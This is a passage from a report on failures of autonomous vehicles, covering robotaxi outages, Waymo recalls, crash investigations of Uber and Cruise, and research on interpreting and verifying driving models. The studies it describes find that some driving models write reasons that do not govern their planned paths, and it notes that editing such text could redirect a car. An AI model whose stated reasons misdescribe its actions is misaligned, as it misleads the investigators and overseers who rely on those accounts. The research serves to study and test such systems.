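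Reports also differ on how long people were stuck. Internet Info Agency says that some cars stood on an expressway for over 30 minutes, while Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, says that passengers were stranded for hours. Both could be true of different cars. The police reported no injuries, but Wang mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis. Passengers could open the doors, according to the traffic officer, but some hesitated to get out, understandably, since witnesses saw cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads. A stop that counts as minimal risk for the car can leave its passenger in danger both inside the car and outside it.

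The sudden stoppage suggests a common cause. If 1,000 cars each broke down independently once every 100 hours on average, about ten would stop in an hour, and the chance of 100 stopping in that time would be negligible. There are also no reports of a blackout, storm or other condition that might have disrupted many cars at once.

Several reports attribute the stoppage to communications problems, but none of them is official. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service told local media the problem was linked to network abnormalities. Another representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread fault (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Experts cited by Internet Info Agency thought the cars had probably lost a communication link. Baidu had not made a statement about the cause when these articles appeared.

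If a link did fail, the fault was probably in Baidu's cloud service or its connection to the cars, not in the city's mobile network. Phones seem to have worked, since passengers were looking at the app, which still showed their trips as normal, and people were posting about the stoppage on social media that evening. This is a guess, because the cars may use a different mobile network from their passengers.

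It is also unclear why the cars stopped where they did. ChinaEVHome, citing the authorities, says that a built-in safety check probably brought them to a minimal risk stop, but the police notice, as TechNode and Reuters report it, mentions only a system failure. American companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact with its remote staff typically pulls over. A car can do that only if its onboard software still works and its designers let it keep driving long enough to find a safe place. In Wuhan, either the failure affected the driving software, or the cars could have driven on but were programmed to stop, which would be much easier to fix.

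Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan and later resumed it, and China temporarily stopped issuing new licences for automated vehicles. Neither step shows what went wrong. Outsiders in San Francisco can at least check a company's account against the fire department's records, but in Wuhan they have little information from the company and few independent records to compare it with.

### How much had to do with learning?

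A 2024 failure outside transport stopped many computers at once without involving any machine-learned decision. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its software. The file made the software look for a 21st piece of input where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that this disabled about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automatic tool, but a bug in the tool let the file pass.

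An over-the-air repair is quick only when the vehicle can still receive it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Most of the cars in San Francisco recovered by themselves, which limited the damage. If an update had crashed their driving computers instead, and 20 crews had each needed half an hour per car, clearing 829 cars would have taken about 21 hours.

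The CrowdStrike failure did not depend on machine learning. It was the kind of rare event that affects many machines at once and causes most of a fleet's worst days. The Wuhan failure may have been similar. If the cars stopped because they had lost a central service, a fleet using only hand-written driving rules could have stopped in the same way.

Learning may have played a larger part in San Francisco. Staffing and design explain why the cars waited so long, but according to Waymo, the cars sent requests because they were uncertain. The timing may support this. If the cars had sent requests at a fixed share of dark signals, requests should have surged at around 3 pm, when the most customers were without power. They surged at about 5 pm instead, around sunset. A junction with no signals, no street lamps and many impatient drivers is more unusual at night than in the afternoon, so the learned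 system may have become less certain.

Heavier evening traffic or greater demand for rides could have had the same effect, and Waymo has not said why the requests rose when they did. The company could find out from its records, which should show how many requests the cars made each hour, at which junctions, and how often the assistants simply confirmed what the car already planned to do. If the assistants nearly always confirmed the plan, the cars were making unnecessary requests, and the remedy is for them to make fewer. If the assistants often corrected the plan, the driving software is weaker at dark junctions than the 7,000 crossings suggest, and reducing the requests would keep streets clear but create a risk of collisions.

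## Recall records: one defect in every vehicle

Waymo blamed the San Francisco stoppages on a backlog of requests, and outsiders can't tell how much its driving software contributed. A recall removes some of that doubt, because the manufacturer itself declares a safety defect. The manufacturer must tell NHTSA how many vehicles have the defect, how the defect affects their behavior, and how they will be repaired.

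Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed recall reports about school buses, flooded roads and freeway roadworks. Each time, it estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. The known incidents involved a small fraction of those cars, but all the cars ran the same software, so any of them might have done the same in that situation.

### Driving past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo admitted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, that cars which had stopped or were stopping "would proceed again before the school bus had deactivated its flashing lights".

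Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. When a car was waiting behind or opposite a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this before 20 August 2025, when a routine software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do and so introduced the fault in every one of Waymo's driverless cars.

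Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. A media report of an incident in Atlanta that day led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's engineers found the fault the same month, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

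Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. Five happened after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district about software updates. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, but CBT News reports another case on 1 December, which a missing update can't explain. The next day, Waymo's safety board decided to declare a recall, though every car already had the repair. Before Waymo filed the recall, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had asked whether the company planned to file one.

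The update could not prevent an empty Waymo from passing a school bus that was picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

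A person made the immediate mistake, but the software also performed poorly. It needed human help to assess a bus with strobing red lights on a clear morning, and it accepted a wrong answer, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. Human drivers did worse, with five other vehicles passing the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting.

### Driving into floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept the car into a creek, SFist reports. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, says that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

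Waymo listed only that one event, though SFist mentions videos of its cars stalled in flooded streets in Austin and similar incidents in other cities. SFist also suggests that Waymo had overcorrected, because some of its earlier cars had stopped in traffic for small puddles. This is a guess, but it is plausible, since a change that stops cars from braking for puddles could easily make them too likely to drive into floods.

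On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where a fast road was likely to flood. This repair shrank the operational design domain but did not change how the cars react to water. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe its final remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published one since.

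A month after the accident, the interim repair failed in Atlanta. During storms on 20 May, another empty car drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of the signals it uses. Weather controls work only if someone predicts the flood. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do if a water main burst.

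A passenger named Knudsen told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her taxi had driven into a flooded road at normal speed, which the recall doesn't cover. If she is right, the car may not have recognised the water, whereas the one in San Antonio detected it and slowed down. She also said that a customer service agent had earlier manually reversed the taxi out of a flooded car park. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account that its remote staff only give advice, but a passenger can't see who or what is controlling the car.

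### Driving into freeway roadworks

The third recall covers 3,871 cars that "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it entered a construction zone. Slade remembers signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up.

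The table covers the case to November, and its later dates come from *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has better information on closures | Waymo |
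| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes where crews are working | Waymo |
| 21 May | Waymo announces a pause in freeway driving in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami | Transport Topics |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates every driverless car | Waymo |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways | Waymo |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame | Potter |
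| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | Potter |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Potter |
| 17 November | The order becomes public | Potter |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, perhaps because it was gradual.

Waymo had to correct this problem twice before the summer. Its April measures dealt with closures that road authorities had planned and signposted. In May, cars entered construction zones in a different way, through gaps between cones. A broader update in June improved the recognition of roadworks, raised their priority relative to other hazards and made a car slow down if it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one.

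No public document explains why three cars still got into the closure on Route 101. They may have had a weaker form of the old fault, or a new fault. According to the filing, Waymo's update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That description doesn't cover the incident on Interstate 280, where police were slowing traffic on an open freeway.

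The failures also cluster strongly by date. The filing and the November reports together describe 16 cars entering roadworks on only four days, and only one car did so alone. Independent failures would have been far more scattered, so the 16 cases amount to something like four independent failures, each involving however many cars happened to come along. A fleet could in principle limit such a cluster to one car by warning the rest as soon as the first goes wrong. Waymo hasn't said how far apart the cars were, so it isn't clear whether there was time for a warning.

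California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit, called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV's order bans both passenger service and driverless testing on freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but continued tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

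Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than earlier ones, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He said Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, so it has a strong commercial reason to satisfy the DMV. Riggs said that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether its vehicles are safer than human drivers there. Coverage in late November gave no date for freeway rides to resume.

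### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can blind them, so Tesla added software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating whether that software works since October 2024. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

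NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes so far, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, too late to react. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

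Tesla began work on an improved version of the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has concerns about that version too, and is looking at six more recent incidents. In March it still didn't know when Tesla had sent out the improved version or which cars had it.

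NHTSA asked for that in July, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), along with every month's mileage in each driving mode. It also requested everything behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" from Tesla, which has given up radar. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of them to 23 September. The case had not led to a recall when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reviewed the federal cases in October.

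### What one update can and cannot do

Shared software made the repairs fast. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days in November 2025 and 3,871 in 13 days in June 2026, and it imposed the flood restrictions on the whole fleet in one day. Waymo owns all its cars, so it did not have to persuade other owners to get the repairs.

But an incomplete repair leaves the same gap in every car, and repairs tend to address only the kind of incident that prompted them. Better information about planned closures didn't stop cars from driving between cones, and weather controls didn't stop a car from entering a flood that arrived before the alert.

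It is also unclear whether one of Tesla's recalls worked. In December 2023, Tesla sent an update to 2,031,220 cars to prevent misuse of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing. As Digital Trends points out, a recall can have a high completion rate even if the update doesn't work, because the rate only measures how many cars received it.

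A quiet period after a repair is weaker evidence that it worked than it seems. Waymo finished its June update 129 days before the incursion of 5 November, and apparently no case was publicly reported in between. If the updated fleet still entered roadworks on an average of one day in 122, at random, it would have a 35% chance of a quiet spell that long. Waymo also added freeway service in Austin in September, so more of its cars could meet a closure that the software couldn't handle.

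### Why recalls give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail. Recall filings give an incomplete count of failures and usually no count of opportunities. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped school buses its cars encountered in the seven weeks when they received the 12 citations.

Guesses don't help much, because reasonable assumptions give violation rates anywhere from one in 180 encounters to one in 9,000. If each of the 3,067 cars met one stopped bus a week, the citations work out at one per 1,800 encounters, or one per 9,000 if each car met one every school day. If the police or the cameras on buses caught only a tenth of the violations, the true rate would be ten times higher in either case.

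The number of recalled vehicles is an even less useful denominator. The risk depends on how far the 3.2 million Teslas drove with FSD on while their cameras had poor visibility, so nine crashes among them does not show that the risk is small. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator thinks some may have gone unreported.

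The number of recalls also doesn't measure how dangerous a company is. Waymo had finished updating its cars two weeks before it decided the school-bus fault deserved a recall. Before making that decision, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. A less forthcoming company, or one with a less persistent regulator, might have sent the same update without filing a recall.

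Recalls reveal dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars illegally pass school buses, because the fault caused no collisions and so would never have shown up in the crash statistics.

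### Was the learned part to blame?

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form in all three filings, so readers have to infer the causes from other details in them.

Developers usually train the models that predict what other road users will do, so a change to a learned model probably triggered the school-bus fault. But the new predictions may have been better on average, and the mistake may have been in a hand-written rule that made the car clear the way for buses. The model and the rule could each have passed their own tests and still failed when combined.

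In San Antonio the car detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping. That decision could have come from a speed rule that an engineer wrote, or from a planner trained on few deep floods. Distribution shift would explain the decision only if it came from the planner.

The construction filing is vaguer still, since "and/or" leaves open whether a given car recognised the roadworks at all. Waymo wrote that its May restrictions would last until it had identified and addressed the root causes. It lifted them in June, so it presumably knew more than it put in the report. The description of the repair doesn't clarify the cause either, because better recognition of roadworks probably means more training, while giving them higher priority could mean changing a single number in a rule. A model trained end to end may have no separate part that caused the fault.

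Whether the defect was in a written rule or a trained model affects how much to trust the repair. Engineers can correct a faulty rule and check its logic by reading it. If they retrain a model, they have to test it again, including in situations it used to handle well.

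## Investigations and model inspection: finding out why a system decided as it did

A recall filing can leave the cause of a defect blank, as Waymo's did, but a crash investigation is supposed to find it. Investigators may fail for three reasons, each with its own remedy: nobody can interpret the model's computation, the car never recorded the data they need, or the company withholds the answer. Waymo withheld information in this way when it refused to say how long its stalled cars had blocked San Francisco's streets.

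### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave the car's data to federal investigators at the NTSB, who could reconstruct the software's actions to a tenth of a second.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
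| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then predicted her path from how the new type of object usually moves, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it and that an unknown object was stationary. It therefore never identified that she was walking steadily across the road, although its sensors had tracked her the whole way.

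The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a hand-written rule called action suppression stopped it from braking for one second. Uber had added the rule because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave her no alert. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

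The discarded history probably mattered more than the programmed delay, although the delay is the most shocking detail. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only to the low 30s mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet.

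Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a crash is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim, made when it already knew the details of the crash.

The timeline doesn't show why the classification kept changing, or what in the laser readings led the software to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Uber could fix the software without knowing this, because a system that keeps a record of an object's past positions can tolerate some errors in classifying it. The model was hard to interpret, but this did not stop the investigation, partly because Uber's software had a separate perception stage whose labels engineers could log. An end-to-end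 model might not have produced any labels to put in the middle column of the table.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on with her underneath.

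Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one from the engineering consultancy Exponent on the car and one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent traced the steps that led to the second movement. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the collision software placed her at the car's side instead of in front. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a front impact but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map, the software rejected that position and looked for another.

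The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

The mislabelled map and the rule for side impacts are ordinary engineering faults. Learned perception may have contributed to the wrong position. But Exponent found that the car's unstable classification of the woman did not affect the second movement, because the collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent took about ten weeks to establish this with Cruise's help. Outsiders cannot fully check its work because Cruise blacked out much of the description of how its collision software works.

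The larger problem was that Cruise withheld information about the dragging. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues about it, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise meant to play the full video instead of describing what it showed. Poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Reporters saw a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the California DMV, though this gap was not in the car's records.

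Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead anyone. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, as Bryant Walker Smith pointed out for Stanford CIS, and its report says almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other over the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, NHTSA received the full video the day after the crash, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging and a later one did not correct it. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and to meet certain conditions for three years. Companies settle for many reasons, but this admission is stronger evidence about intent than the findings of Cruise's own lawyers.

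### The Tesla snapshot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed whether a crucial record still existed. A Tesla on Autopilot had hit a parked Chevrolet in Florida in 2019 and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla partly liable, although the driver admitted he had been distracted. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports an award against the company of $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

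The plaintiffs wanted data that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which recorded what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including the woman. Electrek (2025), in an article very hostile to Tesla, reports, based on trial transcripts, that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's server within about three minutes. Insurance Journal mentions reports that Tesla had deleted some of the data and then denied ever having it. According to The Spokesman-Review, the plaintiffs turned to a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data.

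The verdict does not settle whether anyone at Tesla hid the data on purpose. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the suggestions of deletion may have affected the punitive damages. The main claims about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. A jury can judge both claims without understanding a neural network, but it needs to know what the car detected and when, which is hard to establish if only the manufacturer can read the record.

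### Highlighted pixels

If the software turns a camera image into a path without producing anything in between that a person can read, even complete and public records would not explain its decision. Engineers then have to extract an explanation from the model or train it to write one, and either explanation may be wrong.

A common method colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output most. In 2017, Jinkyu Kim and John Canny tested these highlights on a steering model by masking each highlighted patch and checking whether the steering changed. It changed for some patches but not for others. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the fitted numbers in image-recognition networks with random ones, erasing everything the networks had learned, and some methods still highlighted much the same pixels. Those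 methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture. An investigator who saw a pedestrian highlighted by one of them could easily conclude, wrongly, that the car had taken the pedestrian into account.

### Editing a car's reasons

Many new driving models write one or more sentences about the scene before they plan a path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that some of them produce the text and the path from the same visual information without making the path depend on the text. The text can then sound plausible without describing how the model chose the path.

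Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four openly available models by tampering with what they had written. One of their tests works like this:

1. The model receives a scene, writes its reason and plans a path. It might write that the car should nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right side.
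2. A separate language model rewrites the decision so that it is wrong, for example to nudge right because the truck blocks the left side. It also writes a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning.
3. The researchers substitute each version for the model's own text and have it plan again, with the same images, speed history and random seed.
4. They measure the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one.
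5. They subtract the shift that the paraphrase caused, because a model may react to any change of wording.
6. For scale, they blank out the cameras and measure how far the path moves then.

The table gives the shifts in metres. The last column comes from a separate check of whether the path ended on the side named in the unedited text. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Decision reversed | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated left or right |
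|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 | Too few cases |

Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. It moved ORION's path no more than paraphrasing the text did. Removing the text affected AutoVLA most, so its output seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on the text being right.

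What a car's cameras show should influence its steering more than a sentence does, because otherwise someone could make the car drive into a truck by editing the sentence. But a sentence with little influence on the steering is poor evidence of why the car steered as it did.

AutoVLA's text usually named the correct direction even though changing the text had little effect, so a description can be accurate without causing the decision. The directions stated by the two Alpamayo models were no more accurate than chance. The scoring may partly explain this, because a car that nudges left in a lane curving right can still end up to the right of where it began.

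Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason from the footage. The three models in this test stopped mentioning the object, so their text responded to the images, but their planned paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left but planned almost the same path as before.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on causal questions, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan better paths when the researchers changed the scene in the same way, though with so few models the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

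### Looking inside a model that doesn't brake

Alpamayo 1.5 often wrote that it should stop for a pedestrian and then planned too little braking. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internals to find where the process fails.

Researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They then fitted a simple formula, known as a probe, to the numbers inside the model's visual system. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the probe correctly identified which was which 99.8% of the time. The model therefore contained information about the obstacle, but this information had too little effect on its plan. In every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model planned to drive into it.

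The researchers next removed or changed one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned speed and distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. In another experiment, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

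Because the model already recognised obstacles, training it further to do so wouldn't have fixed the problem. Cercola and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and added a term that pushes each plan away from the obstacle as the model generates it. The share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58% to 14.5%. In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. The main results depend on giving the system the obstacle's exact position, which a real car has to estimate. A version that estimated the position from the model's internal numbers did nearly as well at new simulated sites, but the researchers don't claim that it would work reliably on unfamiliar kinds of scene.

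A probe shows only that information is present. Cercola and colleagues needed the second set of experiments to show that the model barely used it.

### What a solver can prove about ACAS Xu

These experiments cover only the scenes that somebody tries. Formal verification aims to prove a statement about every input within a stated range. Its standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed around a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

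Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

A property combines a range of inputs with a requirement on the outputs. One property covers every case in which both aircraft are flying at high speed and the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and heading almost directly at the drone. In all these cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

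To prove this, a solver searches for an exception. It combines the network's arithmetic, the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the requirement, and looks for numbers that satisfy all three. If it finds some, engineers can replay that case. If it shows that none exist, the network meets the requirement for every input in the range, including untested ones.

The search is hard because each of the network's 300 units has two cases: it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once we know which units output zero, the problem becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities that computers solve easily, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford presented Reluplex, a solver that considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

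Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the researchers checked. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found exceptions in most of the 36 networks it checked for this property. That fault would tend to cause a needless turn rather than a collision. Reluplex also found that one network could advise an unexpected turn when the aircraft had plenty of vertical separation. Some searches ran out of time.

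Current solvers settle most of the ACAS Xu properties within seconds or minutes. They have also handled image networks with millions of fitted numbers, usually to prove that tiny changes to one picture cannot alter the result. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 fitted numbers. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion, roughly 750,000 times as many, and nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about a driving model of that size.

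The main obstacle to verifying a perception model is writing down the property to be checked, and faster solvers wouldn't remove it. Five numbers can define "an aircraft straight ahead", but nobody can list the limits on millions of pixel values that define "a pedestrian in the road". Engineers can more easily verify the simpler software around the model. For example, Cruise could have required that after hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car must not move until the software has located what it hit. Engineers can check a rule like that without understanding the perception network, but someone has to think of the rule before the crash.

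### Can good statistics replace explanations?

People are also poor at explaining their own decisions. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. In Tempe, investigators learned what the operator had been doing from a camera and her phone records, and it would have been unwise to rely on her account instead. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine often depends on treatments nobody fully understands, and that careful evidence of results can matter more than an explanation. On this view, if a fleet has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, we don't need to know how it decides.

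That is a good argument about whether to allow the cars on the road. Requiring full explanations would keep out safer cars and leave the driving to people, who are more dangerous and can't fully explain their decisions either.

A crash rate can show that something is wrong, but it is less useful for repair. It couldn't have shown Uber's engineers that their software was discarding the pedestrian's history, or Cruise's engineers that a lane edge was mislabelled. Engineers can sometimes repair a model without understanding it, as they did by giving ReCogDrive extra training on emergencies, but then only testing can show how widely the repair works.

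Liability depends more on records than on interpreting the model. A court has to decide what caused a crash and whether the maker acted reasonably, and it can do that from a timeline, the design documents and the warnings the company received. Courts have never required an explanation of what happened in a driver's brain. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested before the Benavides trial that jurors might be more willing to blame a product's designers when the marketing promises an autonomous future. If they are, manufacturers will have a stronger motive to withhold data, and access to it will matter more.

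Statistics are weakest at predicting new failures, because a crash rate describes only the conditions in which the fleet has already driven. Knowing why a system failed can help engineers predict failures in other conditions. Once they know that software discards an object's recorded path whenever its label changes, they can expect trouble with anything that is hard to label, such as a person pushing a loaded shopping trolley or riding a mobility scooter under a rain cover. They can then test those cases before a car encounters one on the road.

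## Operating experience and trials in power grids, aviation and rail

Operators of power grids, air traffic control and railways use machine-learned systems mostly for forecasts and advice, so the evidence about how well these systems perform in direct control comes largely from simulation.

| Sector | Forecasting | Advice to staff | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Demand, wind and solar output | A few control-room tools | Simulation only |
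| Air traffic | Congestion and weather | Routes and departure times | Simulation only |
| German rail | Arrival times | Which train should go first | None; dispatchers decide |

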